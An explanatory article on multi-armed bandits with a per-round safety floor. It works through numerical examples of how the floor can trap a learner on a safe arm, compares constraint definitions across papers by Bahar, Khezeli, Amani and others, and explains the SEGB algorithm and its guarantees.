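# Safe exploration in multi-armed bandits: what a safety floor in every round costs, and why exploration under it must be planned

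## What is a bandit problem with a safety floor?

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice among options whose value the chooser does not know at the start. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look alike but pay differently. A bandit problem with a safety floor adds the condition that the reward must stay above a fixed level while the gambler finds out which machine is best. This condition matters most when an experiment can harm someone other than the experimenter, such as a patient or a driver.

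This problem belongs to a wider field called safe exploration, the study of learning by trial and error without causing unacceptable harm. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) divides the field by how researchers model safety. Some make reward the only objective, so a learner must be safe to score well. Others add a constraint, such as a baseline that the reward must always exceed. A safety floor is a constraint of this kind.

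### Arms, rounds and regret

In the basic bandit problem, as described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), a learner has K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round the learner pulls one arm and sees only that arm's reward. The learner therefore has to divide the rounds between exploration (trying arms to learn about them) and exploitation (playing the arm that looks best so far). In medical trials, the original application, each treatment is an arm, each patient is a round, and the health outcome is the reward.

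*Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2019) gives the more everyday example of navigation apps such as Waze, whose operators learn about a road only when somebody drives down it. Suppose an operator, the planner, directs commuters one at a time and has three roads to offer. The motorway always takes the same time. A road's reward is the number of minutes it saves compared with the motorway, so the motorway's reward is 0. Nobody has tried the other two roads. The river road is equally likely to save 6 minutes or add 4, and the hill road is equally likely to save 8 minutes or add 10.

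Those odds are the planner's prior, the beliefs held before any trial. An arm's average reward under the prior is its prior expectation, which is +1 for the river road and −1 for the hill road. After a driver tries a road, the planner's beliefs change, and the road's average reward under the new beliefs is its posterior expectation. If the river road behaves the same way every day, a single trip moves its expectation from +1 to either +6 or −4.

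Welfare is the expected reward summed over all rounds. Each round here serves a different driver, so welfare is also a sum over people (some papers divide it by the number of people, which leaves the ranking of plans unchanged). A plan can have high welfare and still treat one person badly. The driver who tests the hill road loses a minute on average, and any benefit from the discovery goes to later drivers.

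Regret measures the reward lost against a stated benchmark, usually that of always playing the best arm. In Slivkins's notation,

R(T) = μ\*·T − Σ μ(aₜ),

where μ\* is the mean reward of the best arm, aₜ is the arm played in round t, and the sum runs over all T rounds. If the hill road in fact saves 8 minutes and the planner sends ten drivers along the motorway before finding out, those ten rounds add 80 minutes of regret.

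### The floor, slack and mixtures

Bahar and colleagues describe two extreme ways to run such a system. A greedy planner gives every driver the road that looks best on current knowledge. No driver has reason to complain, but the planner learns little. A planner who explores fully sends one driver down each untried road, then sends all later drivers down the best one. This is excellent for a large population but may be bad for the first few drivers.

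A safety floor is a compromise between them. *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2020) defines a version in which the planner has a safe arm, known in advance to meet the floor. In the example, the safe arm is the motorway. In every round, the expected reward of the planner's choice, given everything learned so far, must be at least the reward of the safe arm, which is set at 0.

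Under that floor the planner may not simply send a driver down the hill road, with its expectation of −1. The planner may, however, hold a lottery. A mixture is a lottery over arms from which one arm is drawn and played; Bahar and colleagues call it a portfolio. Take a mixture with probability ½ on the river road and ½ on the hill road. Its expected reward is

½ × (+1) + ½ × (−1) = 0,

which meets the floor exactly. With any more weight on the hill road the expectation would be negative.

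The river road makes this possible because it has slack, the amount by which an arm's expected reward exceeds the floor. If a promising arm has slack s and a doubtful arm falls short of the floor by d, a safe mixture of the two can place probability at most s/(s + d) on the doubtful arm. With s = 1 and d = 1, that is one half. If the river road turns out to save 6 minutes, s rises to 6 and the planner can place probability 6/7 on the hill road. The motorway's expected reward exactly equals the floor, so it has no slack. All the slack in this model comes from arms that are promising or already proven. An untried arm's slack can disappear with the first pull, so a learner who never breaks the floor can end up stuck with a poor option.

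In some other models, the safe arm's expected reward is above the floor. Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, start from a baseline arm whose expected reward is at least b₀ and set the floor at a lower level b. They describe the difference b₀ − b as a kind of "exploration budget", available in full in every round. In a clinic, this would mean accepting a small expected loss compared with the best treatment known so far.

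A mixture protects the driver only before the lottery is drawn. If the lottery picks the hill road, the driver's expected reward is −1. *Fiduciary Bandits* therefore also contains a stricter condition, under which the recommended arm itself must be no worse in expectation than the default. In the three-road example, the hill road could then never be recommended.

### Four choices that define a floor

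Papers on safe bandits use the word "safe" for conditions that differ a good deal. Most of the difference comes down to four choices.

A floor can apply to each round or to the running total. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a company that wants to test new versions of its website but must never have lost more than 10% of its usual revenue to date. If the usual page earns 10 a day, nine ordinary days bring in 90, and on the tenth day the company may risk a page that earns nothing, because 90 is still 90% of the 100 it would otherwise have had. A per-round floor of 9 would forbid showing that page alone on any day. As Khezeli and Bitar note, a learner who stays above a given level in every round also stays above it in total, but the website example shows that the converse is false. A running total is a poor safeguard when every round is a different person,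 because one driver's good trip does not help the next driver.

A floor can also apply to either expected reward or realised reward, the amount actually received. The two can differ widely when some arms are more variable than others. Suppose a clinic's limit on toxicity is 10, and two doses both have an expected toxicity of 8. The first dose has a toxicity of 7 or 9 with equal probability, and the second 3 or 13. Both respect the limit in expectation, but the second exceeds it for half of the patients who receive it. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, argue for limiting the realised cost in each round for this reason. In their model, a larger dose increases both the average toxicity and its random variation. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, apply the idea to the running total. The learner starts with a budget B, adds every realised reward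 to it, and must stop permanently when the budget reaches zero.

The third choice is whose information counts. Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Individually Rational Recommender System under Stochastic Order*, contrast a floor judged on everything the planner has learned with incentive compatibility, which is judged on what the user knows. Slivkins defines incentive compatibility as the requirement that the recommended arm have the highest expected reward of all arms, given the prior, the planner's known method and the recommendation itself. The same recommendation can satisfy one condition and violate the other. A planner who has not yet tested the hill road knows that its expected reward is −1, so sending a driver there alone breaks a floor of 0 on the planner's information. The driver hears only "take the hill road" and may reasonably suspect that an earlier driver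 found it fast. If the planner experiments rarely enough, the expected reward given what the driver knows is positive.

A floor may hold with certainty or only with high probability. A planner with a prior can calculate the expected reward of any mixture exactly and never break the floor. Without a prior, the learner has to estimate the arms from data, and the estimates can be wrong. Khezeli and Bitar therefore require the expected reward to be at least b with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small tolerated risk. In *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019) also require a limit to hold in every round with high probability, and their limit depends on an unknown quantity. A common method is to play only arms that would be safe under every hypothesis the data have not yet excluded. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*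 (2025) applies this method to a floor set at a fraction of a baseline reward.

Bahar and colleagues present their 2020 floor, which holds with certainty, as a strengthening of the one in Amani and colleagues. It does hold more often, but "expected" means something different in the two settings. With a prior, the expectation averages over the planner's uncertainty about the arms. The even lottery between the river and hill roads therefore meets the floor of 0 with certainty even if the roads in fact lose 4 and 10 minutes. In Khezeli and Bitar's model, the expected reward is the arm's true average, and an arm below the floor is allowed only when the estimates are wrong. A floor on realised rewards usually cannot be guaranteed with certainty. Riou and colleagues point out that if each pull wins or loses 1 and every arm can lose, any learner may lose B times in a row. With B = 5 and a 40% chance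 of loss on the best arm, the probability of losing the first five pulls is at least 0.4⁵, about 1%.

| Model | Floor covers | Quantity limited | Judged on the information of | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahar and colleagues, 2019, 2020 and 2025 | each round | expected reward of the mixture, under the prior | planner | certain |
| Incentive compatibility in Slivkins | each round | expected reward of the recommended arm, against every other arm | user | certain |
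| Khezeli and Bitar | each round | true mean reward | planner | high probability |
| Amani and colleagues | each round | a linear function of the action, with unknown coefficients | planner | high probability |
| Dragazis and Pacchiano | each round | realised cost, kept below a ceiling | planner | high probability |
| Wu and colleagues | running total | expected or realised reward | planner | high probability, or in expectation |
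| Riou and colleagues | running total | realised reward | planner | none; play ends at ruin |

### Fixed and noisy rewards

In Slivkins's basic model, rewards are noisy. Each pull of an arm is an independent draw from that arm's distribution, so one high reward is weak evidence that the arm is good. The learner has to average over many pulls. After N pulls of an arm, the margin of error is proportional to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many pulls. Much of bandit theory is about how to divide pulls among the arms.

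All three papers by Bahar and colleagues remove the noise by assuming that each arm's reward is drawn once from a known prior and then stays constant, so one pull reveals it. Without a floor, the problem is then trivial. The planner sends one driver down the river road and one down the hill road, and everybody after that takes the best of the three roads. Half the time this is the hill road, which saves 8 minutes. A quarter of the time it is the river road, which saves 6, and in the remaining quarter it is the motorway, which saves nothing. The average is ½ × 8 + ¼ × 6 + ¼ × 0 = 5.5 minutes per driver. With 1,000 drivers, expected welfare is 5,489 minutes, against 5,500 if the planner had known every road's reward from the start.

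Bahar and colleagues concede that the assumption is limiting, and real roads do change from day to day. But it isolates planning. Since one pull of each arm would reveal everything there is to learn, any remaining difficulty must come from the floor, and from the order and mixtures in which the planner tries the arms.

### Cost of the floor and planning loss

A planner who respects a floor can fall short of the unconstrained optimum for two reasons. The first is the cost of the floor, which is the welfare gap between the best unconstrained rule and the best rule that respects the floor. The second is planning loss, the gap between that best safe rule and the safe rule the planner uses. For the three roads, we can calculate both in long-run welfare, the expected reward per round once learning has stopped.

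The best unconstrained rule reaches 5.5, as above. The best safe rule opens with the even lottery between the river road and the hill road:

- If the lottery picks the hill road, the planner can still test the river road afterwards, whatever the first driver found. The planner learns everything, and long-run welfare averages 5.5.
- If it picks the river road, there is an even chance that the road saves 6 minutes. That is slack enough to test the hill road later, for an average of (8 + 6)/2 = 7. Otherwise the river road costs 4 minutes, no safe mixture can include the hill road any more, and everyone takes the motorway for a reward of 0. The average of the two cases is 3.5.

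The lottery is therefore worth (5.5 + 3.5)/2 = 4.5, and the cost of the floor is 1 minute per driver. A planner who sends the first driver down the river road alone also obeys the floor in every round, but reaches only 3.5 and has a planning loss of 1 minute. The greedy planner, who never tests the hill road, reaches 3 and has a planning loss of 1.5 minutes.

The cost of the floor is the reward lost by protecting each driver, and the planner can reduce it only by weakening that protection. Planning loss adds no protection for anyone. Published results often cover only one of these losses or combine them with other losses. When Bahar and colleagues call an algorithm "asymptotically optimal", they compare it with the best rule that respects the floor, so the claim concerns planning loss and not the cost of the floor, which *Fiduciary Bandits* analyses separately. Amani and colleagues measure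 regret against the best safe action, chosen with full knowledge. Their measure excludes the reward lost because the safety limit forbids some actions, and it combines the loss from poor planning with the ordinary loss from learning from noisy data.

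## How can a learner that is safe in every round lose welfare for ever?

In the three-road example, a planner who started with the river road alone met the floor every day and still lost a minute per driver. An example with two new arms shows more clearly where such a loss comes from and why it never ends. As before, the safe arm's reward and the floor are both 0, and rewards are fixed.

- Arm A pays 3 or −1 with equal chance, so its mean is 1.
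- Arm B pays 9 with chance 1/5 and −3.5 with chance 4/5, so its mean is 1.8 − 2.8 = −1.

B usually fails, but its good outcome is three times A's. A planner with no safety floor tests A and B, then keeps whichever of the three arms is best. One time in five that is B, which yields 9 a round. Otherwise the best arm is equally likely to be A, at 3, or the safe arm, at 0, for an average of 1.5. Long-run welfare is therefore 1/5 × 9 + 4/5 × 1.5 = 3.0.

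### Testing A alone

The obvious first move under the floor is to play A. Its expected reward is the highest of the three arms and one unit above the floor, so A is the best choice for the first person served.

Half the time, A's reward is 3. The planner then has a proven arm with slack 3, and B falls short of the floor by 1, so a safe lottery between them can pick B with probability 3/(3 + 1) = 3/4. If the lottery picks A, the planner learns nothing and repeats the lottery in the next round. Reaching B takes 4/3 rounds on average, and the chance that B is still untried after five rounds is (1/4)⁵, less than 0.1%. Bahar and colleagues observe in *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety* that a single arm with a known positive reward lets a planner test every other arm in finite time. Here the planner ends up with a reward of 9 from B one time in five and 3 from A otherwise, an average of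 4.2.

The other half of the time, A pays −1. B pays −1 on average, so a mixture with weight a on A and b on B has an expected reward of −(a + b). This is below the floor unless both weights are zero, so the planner can play only the safe arm, which pays 0 in every later round. Averaging the two halves gives a long-run welfare of (4.2 + 0)/2 = 2.1.

A planner in this position can calculate how much reward it loses because of the floor. One pull of B would lose 1 in expectation and raise the average reward of every later round from 0 to 1.8. The floor forbids the pull because it depends only on B's mean, while the value of testing B depends on how good B might be. If B's possible rewards were 99 and −26 with the same odds, its mean would still be −1, and the planner still could not try it.

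### Testing A and B in a lottery

Suppose the planner instead starts with an even lottery between A and B, which has an expected reward of 0 and so just meets the floor.

If the lottery picks A, the planner is in the position described above, where long-run welfare averages 2.1. If it picks B, the planner learns what B pays and can still play A alone whatever the result, because A's mean is 1. The planner therefore keeps B if it pays 9 and otherwise tests A, so long-run welfare averages 1/5 × 9 + 4/5 × 1.5 = 3.0, the same as with no floor. The average over the lottery is (2.1 + 3.0)/2 = 2.55.

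No safe rule does better. The outcome is worth 2.1 if the planner pulls untried arm A first and 3.0 if it pulls untried arm B first, so the best rule maximizes the chance that B comes first. The safety floor caps that chance at one half. Giving some weight to the safe arm only delays the first test of an untried arm.

The floor therefore lowers welfare by 3.0 − 2.55 = 0.45 in every later round, and opening with A alone adds a planning loss of 2.55 − 2.1 = 0.45. A greedy planner averages only 1.5, because it also opens with A but never tests B after finding that A yields 3.

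### The price of unspent slack

Between these two openings lie all the lotteries that give B a chance q of less than one half and A the rest. The expected reward in round one is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q.

Since the floor is 0, this is also the slack s that the planner leaves unspent, so q = (1 − s)/2. Long-run welfare is then

2.1 × (1 − q) + 3.0 × q = 2.1 + 0.9q = 2.55 − 0.45s.

Each unit of unused slack raises the first person's expected reward by one unit, but lowers it by 0.45 for every person who comes after learning has stopped. At s = 1 the planner plays only A, and the formula gives 2.1.

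The figure of 0.9 comes from a single case. Testing A first does lasting harm only if A is bad and B is good, which has a chance of 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10, and the loss is then 9 a round. In every other case the order makes no difference in the long run. For any pair of arms like these, with independent rewards, a safe arm at 0, a promising arm of mean μ and a doubtful arm that falls short of the floor by d, the same argument gives an exchange rate of

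P(promising arm is bad) × E[max(doubtful arm, 0)] / (μ + d).

For A and B that is 1/2 × 1.8 / 2 = 0.45. For the river and hill roads it is 1/2 × 4 / 2 = 1, the planning loss of one minute per driver found earlier. Leaving slack unused loses a lot of welfare when the promising arm is likely to disappoint and the doubtful arm could be very good.

### How many rounds it takes

With only one round, nobody can use what the planner learns, so the ranking reverses. Playing A alone yields 1 and the lottery yields 0. The table gives the expected total reward for both openings, assuming the planner makes the best safe choices after the first pull.

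| Rounds | A alone first | Even lottery first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 2.05 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 4.30 |
| 10 | 17.10 | 21.35 |
| 100 | 206.10 | 250.85 |

The lottery is ahead from the third round on, so the horizon does not have to be long. With other arms, the lottery could take much longer to get ahead, depending on how quickly the later gains make up for the reward given up in round one.

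The horizon also affects later choices. Suppose a planner has found that A's reward is 3. Each time it holds the lottery with B, it gives up that 3 in expectation, but once B is known it gains an average of 1.2 a round. In this example, the lottery is worth holding only if at least five rounds remain, including the current one. Bahar and colleagues designed their algorithm for an endless horizon and acknowledge that it can be sub-optimal in a finite one, partly because it keeps testing arms when too few rounds are left to benefit.

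### Why the loss never heals

More rounds don't help a planner who is confined to the safe arm, although they usually help a learner by bringing more data. The safe arm gives a reward of 0 whether B is worth 9 or −3.5, so after a thousand pulls of it the chance that B is good is still 1/5. The planner's information never changes, so the set of safe mixtures doesn't either.

Regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Compared with always playing the best arm, a planner who opens with A alone loses an average of 0.9 per round in the long run, or about 900 over 1,000 rounds, and one who opens with the lottery loses about 450. Individual losses differ widely from these averages. A planner who tests A first still ends up with the best arm nine times in ten, but one time in ten loses 9 per round for ever. The planner cannot detect this loss from the record, because a long run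 of zeros would also appear if the safe arm were the best.

Bahar and colleagues illustrate the trap with four arms whose rewards follow normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 2, 1, −1 and −2. A planner may safely play the two promising arms, those with positive means, one after the other. If both turn out negative, only the safe arm remains, even if both doubtful arms are positive. They advise treating the promising arms as a "budget" for testing the others, for example by opening with a lottery that plays the arm of mean 2 with probability 1/3 and the arm of mean −1 with probability 2/3. The reasoning is sound, but they call the chance that both promising arms are negative and both doubtful arms positive non-negligible, when for these distributions it is about 1 in 77,000. How much planning matters depends heavily on the prior, and the trap is a serious concern when promising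 arms often fail, as A does.

A high reward from the default arm can also end exploration if it raises the floor. *Fiduciary Bandits*, by Bahar and colleagues, sets the floor at whatever reward the users' default arm turns out to give. In one of its examples, the default's reward is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 30, and the two alternatives have means of 10 and 5. The planner has to start with the default. If the default gives 11, both alternatives have means below the floor, so no safe mixture can include either of them, although the better one has a 9 in 21 chance of giving more than 11. This loss is due entirely to the floor, because the planner was not allowed to start any other way.

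### Learners who stop without a floor

A learner can also settle on a poor arm when no floor exists. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974), an early economic study of this problem, treats a seller's possible prices as the arms of a bandit, because a seller learns how customers respond to a price only by charging it. According to *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), Rothschild asked whether a seller who follows the optimal policy is certain to learn the true demand eventually. He showed that, with a finite set of prices, this is not always so. Failure to learn the true demand is known as incomplete learning.

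Rothschild's seller values future income but discounts it, so a sale next year counts for less than a sale today. The policy is optimal for such a seller, who may stop experimenting because experiments have an opportunity cost, as Loginova and Taylor (2006) explain in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*.

Their two-customer version of the problem shows how this works. Each customer will pay either 1 or a lower amount, say 0.6, and the seller does not know the probability that a customer will pay 1. Every customer accepts the low price, so the seller learns nothing by charging it. Suppose the seller considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. Charging 0.6 twice brings in 1.2. Charging the first customer 1 brings in 0.5 on average. If that customer buys, the seller's estimate of the probability rises to 2/3, so the seller charges 1 again. If the customer refuses, the seller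 returns to 0.6. The expected total is 0.5 + 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 0.6, or about 1.13. The seller therefore charges 0.6 both times and never learns about demand, even though the high price had a 40% chance of being better.

With four customers, opening with the high price becomes the better choice, worth 2.43 against 2.40 for charging the low price throughout, because the longer future makes the experiment worthwhile. A longer future doesn't help the planner who has found that A yields −1, because the floor rules out B however many rounds remain.

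Harrison and colleagues show that a seller who always charges the price with the highest expected profit from the next customer can keep charging the wrong price forever. In one of their examples, the probability of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. At a price of 1, both formulas give one half, so the seller learns nothing from a sale or a refusal about which formula is correct. If the seller assigns probability 2/3 to the second formula, the price with the highest expected profit is exactly 1. The seller charges 1, the belief doesn't change, and so the seller charges 1 again for every later customer. The best price is about 0.78 if the first formula is correct and 1.33 if the second is, so the seller permanently loses about 8% of expected revenue in the first case and 6% in the second.

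Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, give a general condition under which a greedy learner with noisy rewards and no prior fails in this way. In a simple case, two arms pay 0 or 1, and the learner samples each once at the start. If the better arm returns 0 and the other returns 1, the learner never tries the better arm again, because the other arm's average can never fall to 0. If the arms pay 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, this happens with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the learner then loses an average of 0.1 per round for ever.

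The general result of Slivkins and colleagues covers a finite set of possible reward patterns and depends on whether there is what they call a decoy. A decoy is a false hypothesis that is right about the reward of one inferior arm but wrongly makes that arm the best. If a decoy exists, then after one initial sample of each arm the greedy learner has some chance of playing the inferior arm for ever, so its expected regret grows linearly. If none exists, regret grows only logarithmically. They acknowledge that the chance of getting stuck may be very small.

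The trap under a floor has the same structure. When B is worth 9 but a planner is left with the safe arm, the hypothesis that B is worth −3.5 is a decoy, because it correctly predicts the safe arm's reward of 0 but wrongly implies that the safe arm is best. After A has returned −1, a greedy planner with no floor and a careful planner with one both play the safe arm in every round and learn nothing from it.

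A rule that is optimal on average can also end this way. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) calls incomplete learning under an optimal policy "unsettling", because a seller may face only one market and cannot average over others that might have existed. The best safe rule for A and B has the same drawback. One time in 20, the opening lottery picks A, A is bad, and the planner never discovers that B would have given a reward of 9.

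The floor prevents the learner from escaping. Without the floor, the greedy planner can change course in any later round by pulling B once. Harrison and colleagues describe two modified versions of the short-sighted pricing rule that keep the expected total loss below a fixed bound, however many customers arrive. Rothschild's seller could also keep experimenting, but does not consider it worth the money. Under the floor, a planner left with only the safe arm has no permitted action that would reveal anything, even if it is perfectly patient and knows what B could be worth. Its only chance to avoid the trap is before it pulls A.

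## In what order should doubtful arms be tried?

With only A and B, the planner just had to decide how much weight to give B in the first lottery. With more arms, it must also choose which doubtful arm to test first and which promising arm to put at risk. Suppose a third arm, C, pays 1 with chance 1/10 and −2/3 with chance 9/10, so its mean is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. C falls short of the floor by half as much as B. A safe lottery with A can therefore pick C with probability 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2/3, compared with 1/2 for B, but C's best reward is only 1, compared with 9 for B.

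Bahar and colleagues study this choice in *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety* for any number K of arms with independent rewards. In their notation, a mixture that gives each arm a the probability p(a) meets the floor if

Σ p(a) · E[X(a) | everything learned so far] ≥ 0,

where X(a) is the reward of arm a. The planner wants the highest long-run welfare. Bahar and colleagues find a simple rule that achieves it whenever the doubtful arms can be ranked in a strong sense. B and C can't be ranked in that sense, and for them the rule picks the wrong arm.

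### One good find is enough

As the last section showed, a planner who has found one positive reward can test every other arm by repeating a safe lottery. If the known reward is x and a doubtful arm falls short of the floor by d, reaching that arm takes 1 + d/x rounds on average. When d = 2, the average wait is 5 rounds if x = 0.5 and 201 rounds if x = 0.01. Over an infinite horizon, even the longer wait does not affect long-run welfare.

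Bahar and colleagues therefore replace the original problem with a simpler one, in which a positive find reveals all the other arms at once. They write it as a goal Markov decision process, a model in which a decision-maker moves from state to state until it reaches an end state. It works as follows:

- A state is the set of arms that the planner has not yet tried.
- In each state, the planner chooses a safe mixture of untried arms, judged by their prior means. The arm that the lottery picks then leaves the set.
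- The process ends when no safe mixture remains, either because the planner has tried every arm or because only doubtful arms are left.
- The payoff at the end is the reward of the best of all K arms if at least one tried arm has a positive reward, and 0 otherwise.

The state doesn't need to record the rewards found so far. If one of them is positive, the planner will eventually learn everything, whatever it does next. If none is positive, the tried arms can't help balance a test of another arm, so the next choice depends only on which arms are left.

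The simpler problem has the same best long-run welfare as the original. Replaying a tried arm reveals nothing, so no algorithm gains from it during the search. Conversely, the planner can turn any policy for the simpler problem into an algorithm for the original by adding the repeated lotteries after a positive find.

### Two arms at a time

Even a single state allows infinitely many safe mixtures. Let V(a) be the long-run welfare the planner can expect if the lottery picks arm a and every later choice is the best one. The planner then wants to maximize

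Σ p(a) · V(a), subject to Σ p(a) · μ(a) ≥ 0 and Σ p(a) = 1,

where μ(a) is the prior mean of arm a and no probability is negative. This is a linear program, because the objective and the constraints are all weighted sums.

Bahar and colleagues show that every safe mixture is a weighted average of simpler ones, each using either one promising arm alone or one promising arm and one doubtful arm. For example, a mixture with weights 0.4 on A, 0.2 on B and 0.4 on C has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The planner could produce it by running the even lottery between A and B 40% of the time and the lottery with weights 1/3 on A and 2/3 on C the other 60%. The mixture's welfare is the same weighted average of the two lotteries' welfare, so it can't be higher than that of the better lottery.

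While doubtful arms remain, playing a promising arm alone is never better than mixing it. A test of a doubtful arm leaves the promising arm untried, with its slack available for another lottery. The only mixtures left to compare are those that put as much weight as possible on the doubtful arm. For a promising arm i and a doubtful arm j, the limit s/(s + d) from the first section becomes

p(j) = μᵢ / (μᵢ + |μⱼ|),

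and arm i gets the rest. In the last section's example of four normally distributed arms, with means of 2, 1, −1 and −2, this probability is 2/3 for the pair 2 and −1, 1/2 for 2 and −2, 1/2 for 1 and −1, and 1/3 for 1 and −2.

The planner can now find the best policy by dynamic programming, solving the smallest sets of untried arms first and using those answers to solve larger sets. There are 2^K sets and at most about K² pairs to compare in each. Bahar and colleagues allow up to K steps per comparison, for a total running time of O(2^K K³). With 20 arms that is about 8 billion steps, and every further arm more than doubles it. In their 2025 paper, they reduce the time to O(2^K K²), which is still exponential in K. The method so far works for any priors.

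### What the order can't change

Suppose no positive find cuts the search short. The planner then tries every arm if it gets through all the doubtful arms before the promising ones run out. Bahar and colleagues prove that the chance of this is the same for every policy that uses the two-arm lotteries above.

The four-arm example shows how it works. A planner who starts with the arms of mean 2 and −1 has a 2/3 chance of testing the doubtful arm first. It then has two promising arms left to pair with the arm of mean −2, and both lotteries miss that arm with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, so the chance of success is 2/3. If the first lottery instead picks the arm of mean 2, the planner has to test both doubtful arms with only the arm of mean 1 as a partner, which succeeds with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The overall chance is

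2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/2.

A planner who starts with the arms of mean 2 and −2 gets 1/2 × 5/6 + 1/2 × 1/6, which is also 1/2.

With a single promising arm, the lemma is easy to prove. The planner has to test each doubtful arm before the promising one comes up, so the chance of succeeding is the product of the factors μᵢ/(μᵢ + |μⱼ|), which doesn't depend on their order. For A, B and C it is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Bahar and colleagues print |μⱼ| in the numerator, which contradicts their mixing formula and would give 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Their formula for a single doubtful arm has the same error. Neither error affects the proof, because the incorrect products don't depend on the order either.

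For larger sets, Bahar and colleagues use a long induction that swaps two arms at a time. A quicker argument gives every arm a candle whose burning time is exponentially distributed, with an average equal to the distance between the arm's mean and the floor. Two candles burn at a time, one promising and one doubtful, and an arm counts as tried when its candle goes out. A partly burned exponential candle has the same distribution of remaining time as a new one, so the doubtful candle goes out first with probability μᵢ/(μᵢ + |μⱼ|), as in the lottery.

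The planner tries every doubtful arm if the total burning time of the doubtful candles is shorter than that of the promising ones. The order in which the candles are lit doesn't change either total, so it doesn't change the chance that every doubtful arm is tried. In the four-arm example, each group has one candle with an average burning time of 1 and one with an average of 2, so by symmetry the chance is 1/2.

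### The best rule for arms that can be ranked

The order does affect which arms the planner has tested if it runs out of promising arms early. The table shows the chances in the four-arm example when no tried arm has a positive reward.

| Doubtful arms tested | Arm of mean −1 first | Arm of mean −2 first |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only the first in the order | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Neither | 1/6 | 1/3 |

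Starting with the better doubtful arm, whose mean is −1, is clearly right here. It makes the planner more likely to test at least one doubtful arm, and if the planner tests only one, that arm is more likely to have a positive reward. The order seldom matters, though, because both promising arms turn out negative only about once in 277 times.

Bahar and colleagues generalize this by assuming that the doubtful arms can be ranked by stochastic dominance. Arm X dominates arm Y if X is at least as likely as Y to reach any given reward, so that P(X ≥ x) ≥ P(Y ≥ x) for every x. The promising arms need not be ranked this way. Arms with normally distributed rewards of equal variance satisfy the assumption, as do arms with the same two possible rewards.

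Under that assumption, the best policy is to mix any untried promising arm with the untried doubtful arm that has the highest mean. The choice of promising arm doesn't matter because, in terms of the candles, once the order of the doubtful arms is fixed, the number tested depends only on the total burning time of the promising group. The planner only has to sort the doubtful arms by their means, which is quick even for thousands of arms.

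The rule can't be proved by showing that testing the better of two doubtful arms always leaves the planner in a better position than testing the worse one, because sometimes it doesn't. Bahar and colleagues give a counterexample in which two doubtful arms each have an even chance of paying a million. The first arm's mean is just below the floor, while the second arm's bad outcome is so terrible that a safe lottery almost never picks it. A planner who has somehow tested the second arm can still test the first almost for certain, and expects about 750,000 a round in the long run. A planner who has tested the first arm will probably never reach the second, and expects about 500,000. It is still right to start with the first arm, as the rule requires, because the planner has almost no chance of testing the second one early.

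The same rule can work with some other floors. Bahar and colleagues suggest replacing each reward in the safety condition with a function of it, for example to give losses extra weight. They say their solution still holds if the function agrees with the ranking of the arms. But giving losses extra weight may leave very little to explore. If losses count double, the river road from the first section, which saves 6 minutes or adds 4, scores ½ × 6 − ½ × 8 = −1. It is no longer promising, so the planner can't test either of the new roads.

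### The algorithm and how fast it works

The full algorithm is called SEGB, for "Safe Exploration via GMDP and Bernoulli Trials", where GMDP is the decision process above and a Bernoulli trial is one of the repeated lotteries. It has four steps:

1. Hold a lottery between any untried promising arm and the best untried doubtful arm. If no doubtful arm is left, play a promising arm alone. Continue until an arm yields a positive reward or no promising arm is left.
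2. If no reward was positive, play the safe arm for ever.
3. Otherwise, play each remaining promising arm once, and keep the best arm found so far.
4. Hold lotteries between that arm and each remaining doubtful arm until every arm has been tried. Then play the best arm for ever.

Steps 3 and 4 take time, and Bahar and colleagues bound the resulting loss. Let γ be the largest shortfall of any doubtful arm, and let δ be a lower bound on the best reward in hand when the repeated lotteries begin. Each lottery then tests a new arm with probability at least δ/(δ + γ), so the whole search takes at most K(1 + γ/δ) rounds on average. For a long enough horizon T, they show that SEGB earns at least a fraction

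1 − K(1 + γ/δ)/T

of the best possible welfare under the floor. The floor itself helps here. Because the expected reward is never below 0 during the search, the planner loses at most the time it spends searching.

With four arms, γ = 2 and δ = 1, the search takes up to 12 rounds, and the formula gives 88% of the optimum over 100 rounds and 98.8% over 1,000. If δ is 0.1 instead, the search can take 84 rounds, and the figures fall to 16% and 91.6%. When all rewards are whole numbers between −H and H, the ratio γ/δ is at most H. With ten arms and H = 10, the search therefore takes at most 110 rounds, and the planner gets at least 98.9% of the optimum over 10,000 rounds.

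The 2020 definition of δ is too generous in some cases. It sets δ to the larger of the highest positive reward among the promising arms and the lowest positive reward among the doubtful arms. If A's reward is 3 and B's is 9, then δ is 9, which implies that each lottery tests B with probability at least 9/10. But B's reward is still unknown at that point, so the planner has to pair B with A, and the true probability is 3/4. In 2025, Bahar and colleagues defined δ from the promising arms alone and replaced 1/δ with its expected value. For A and B, the new bound is 2 × (1 + 1/3), or about 2.7 rounds, which guarantees 97.3% of the optimum over 100 rounds.

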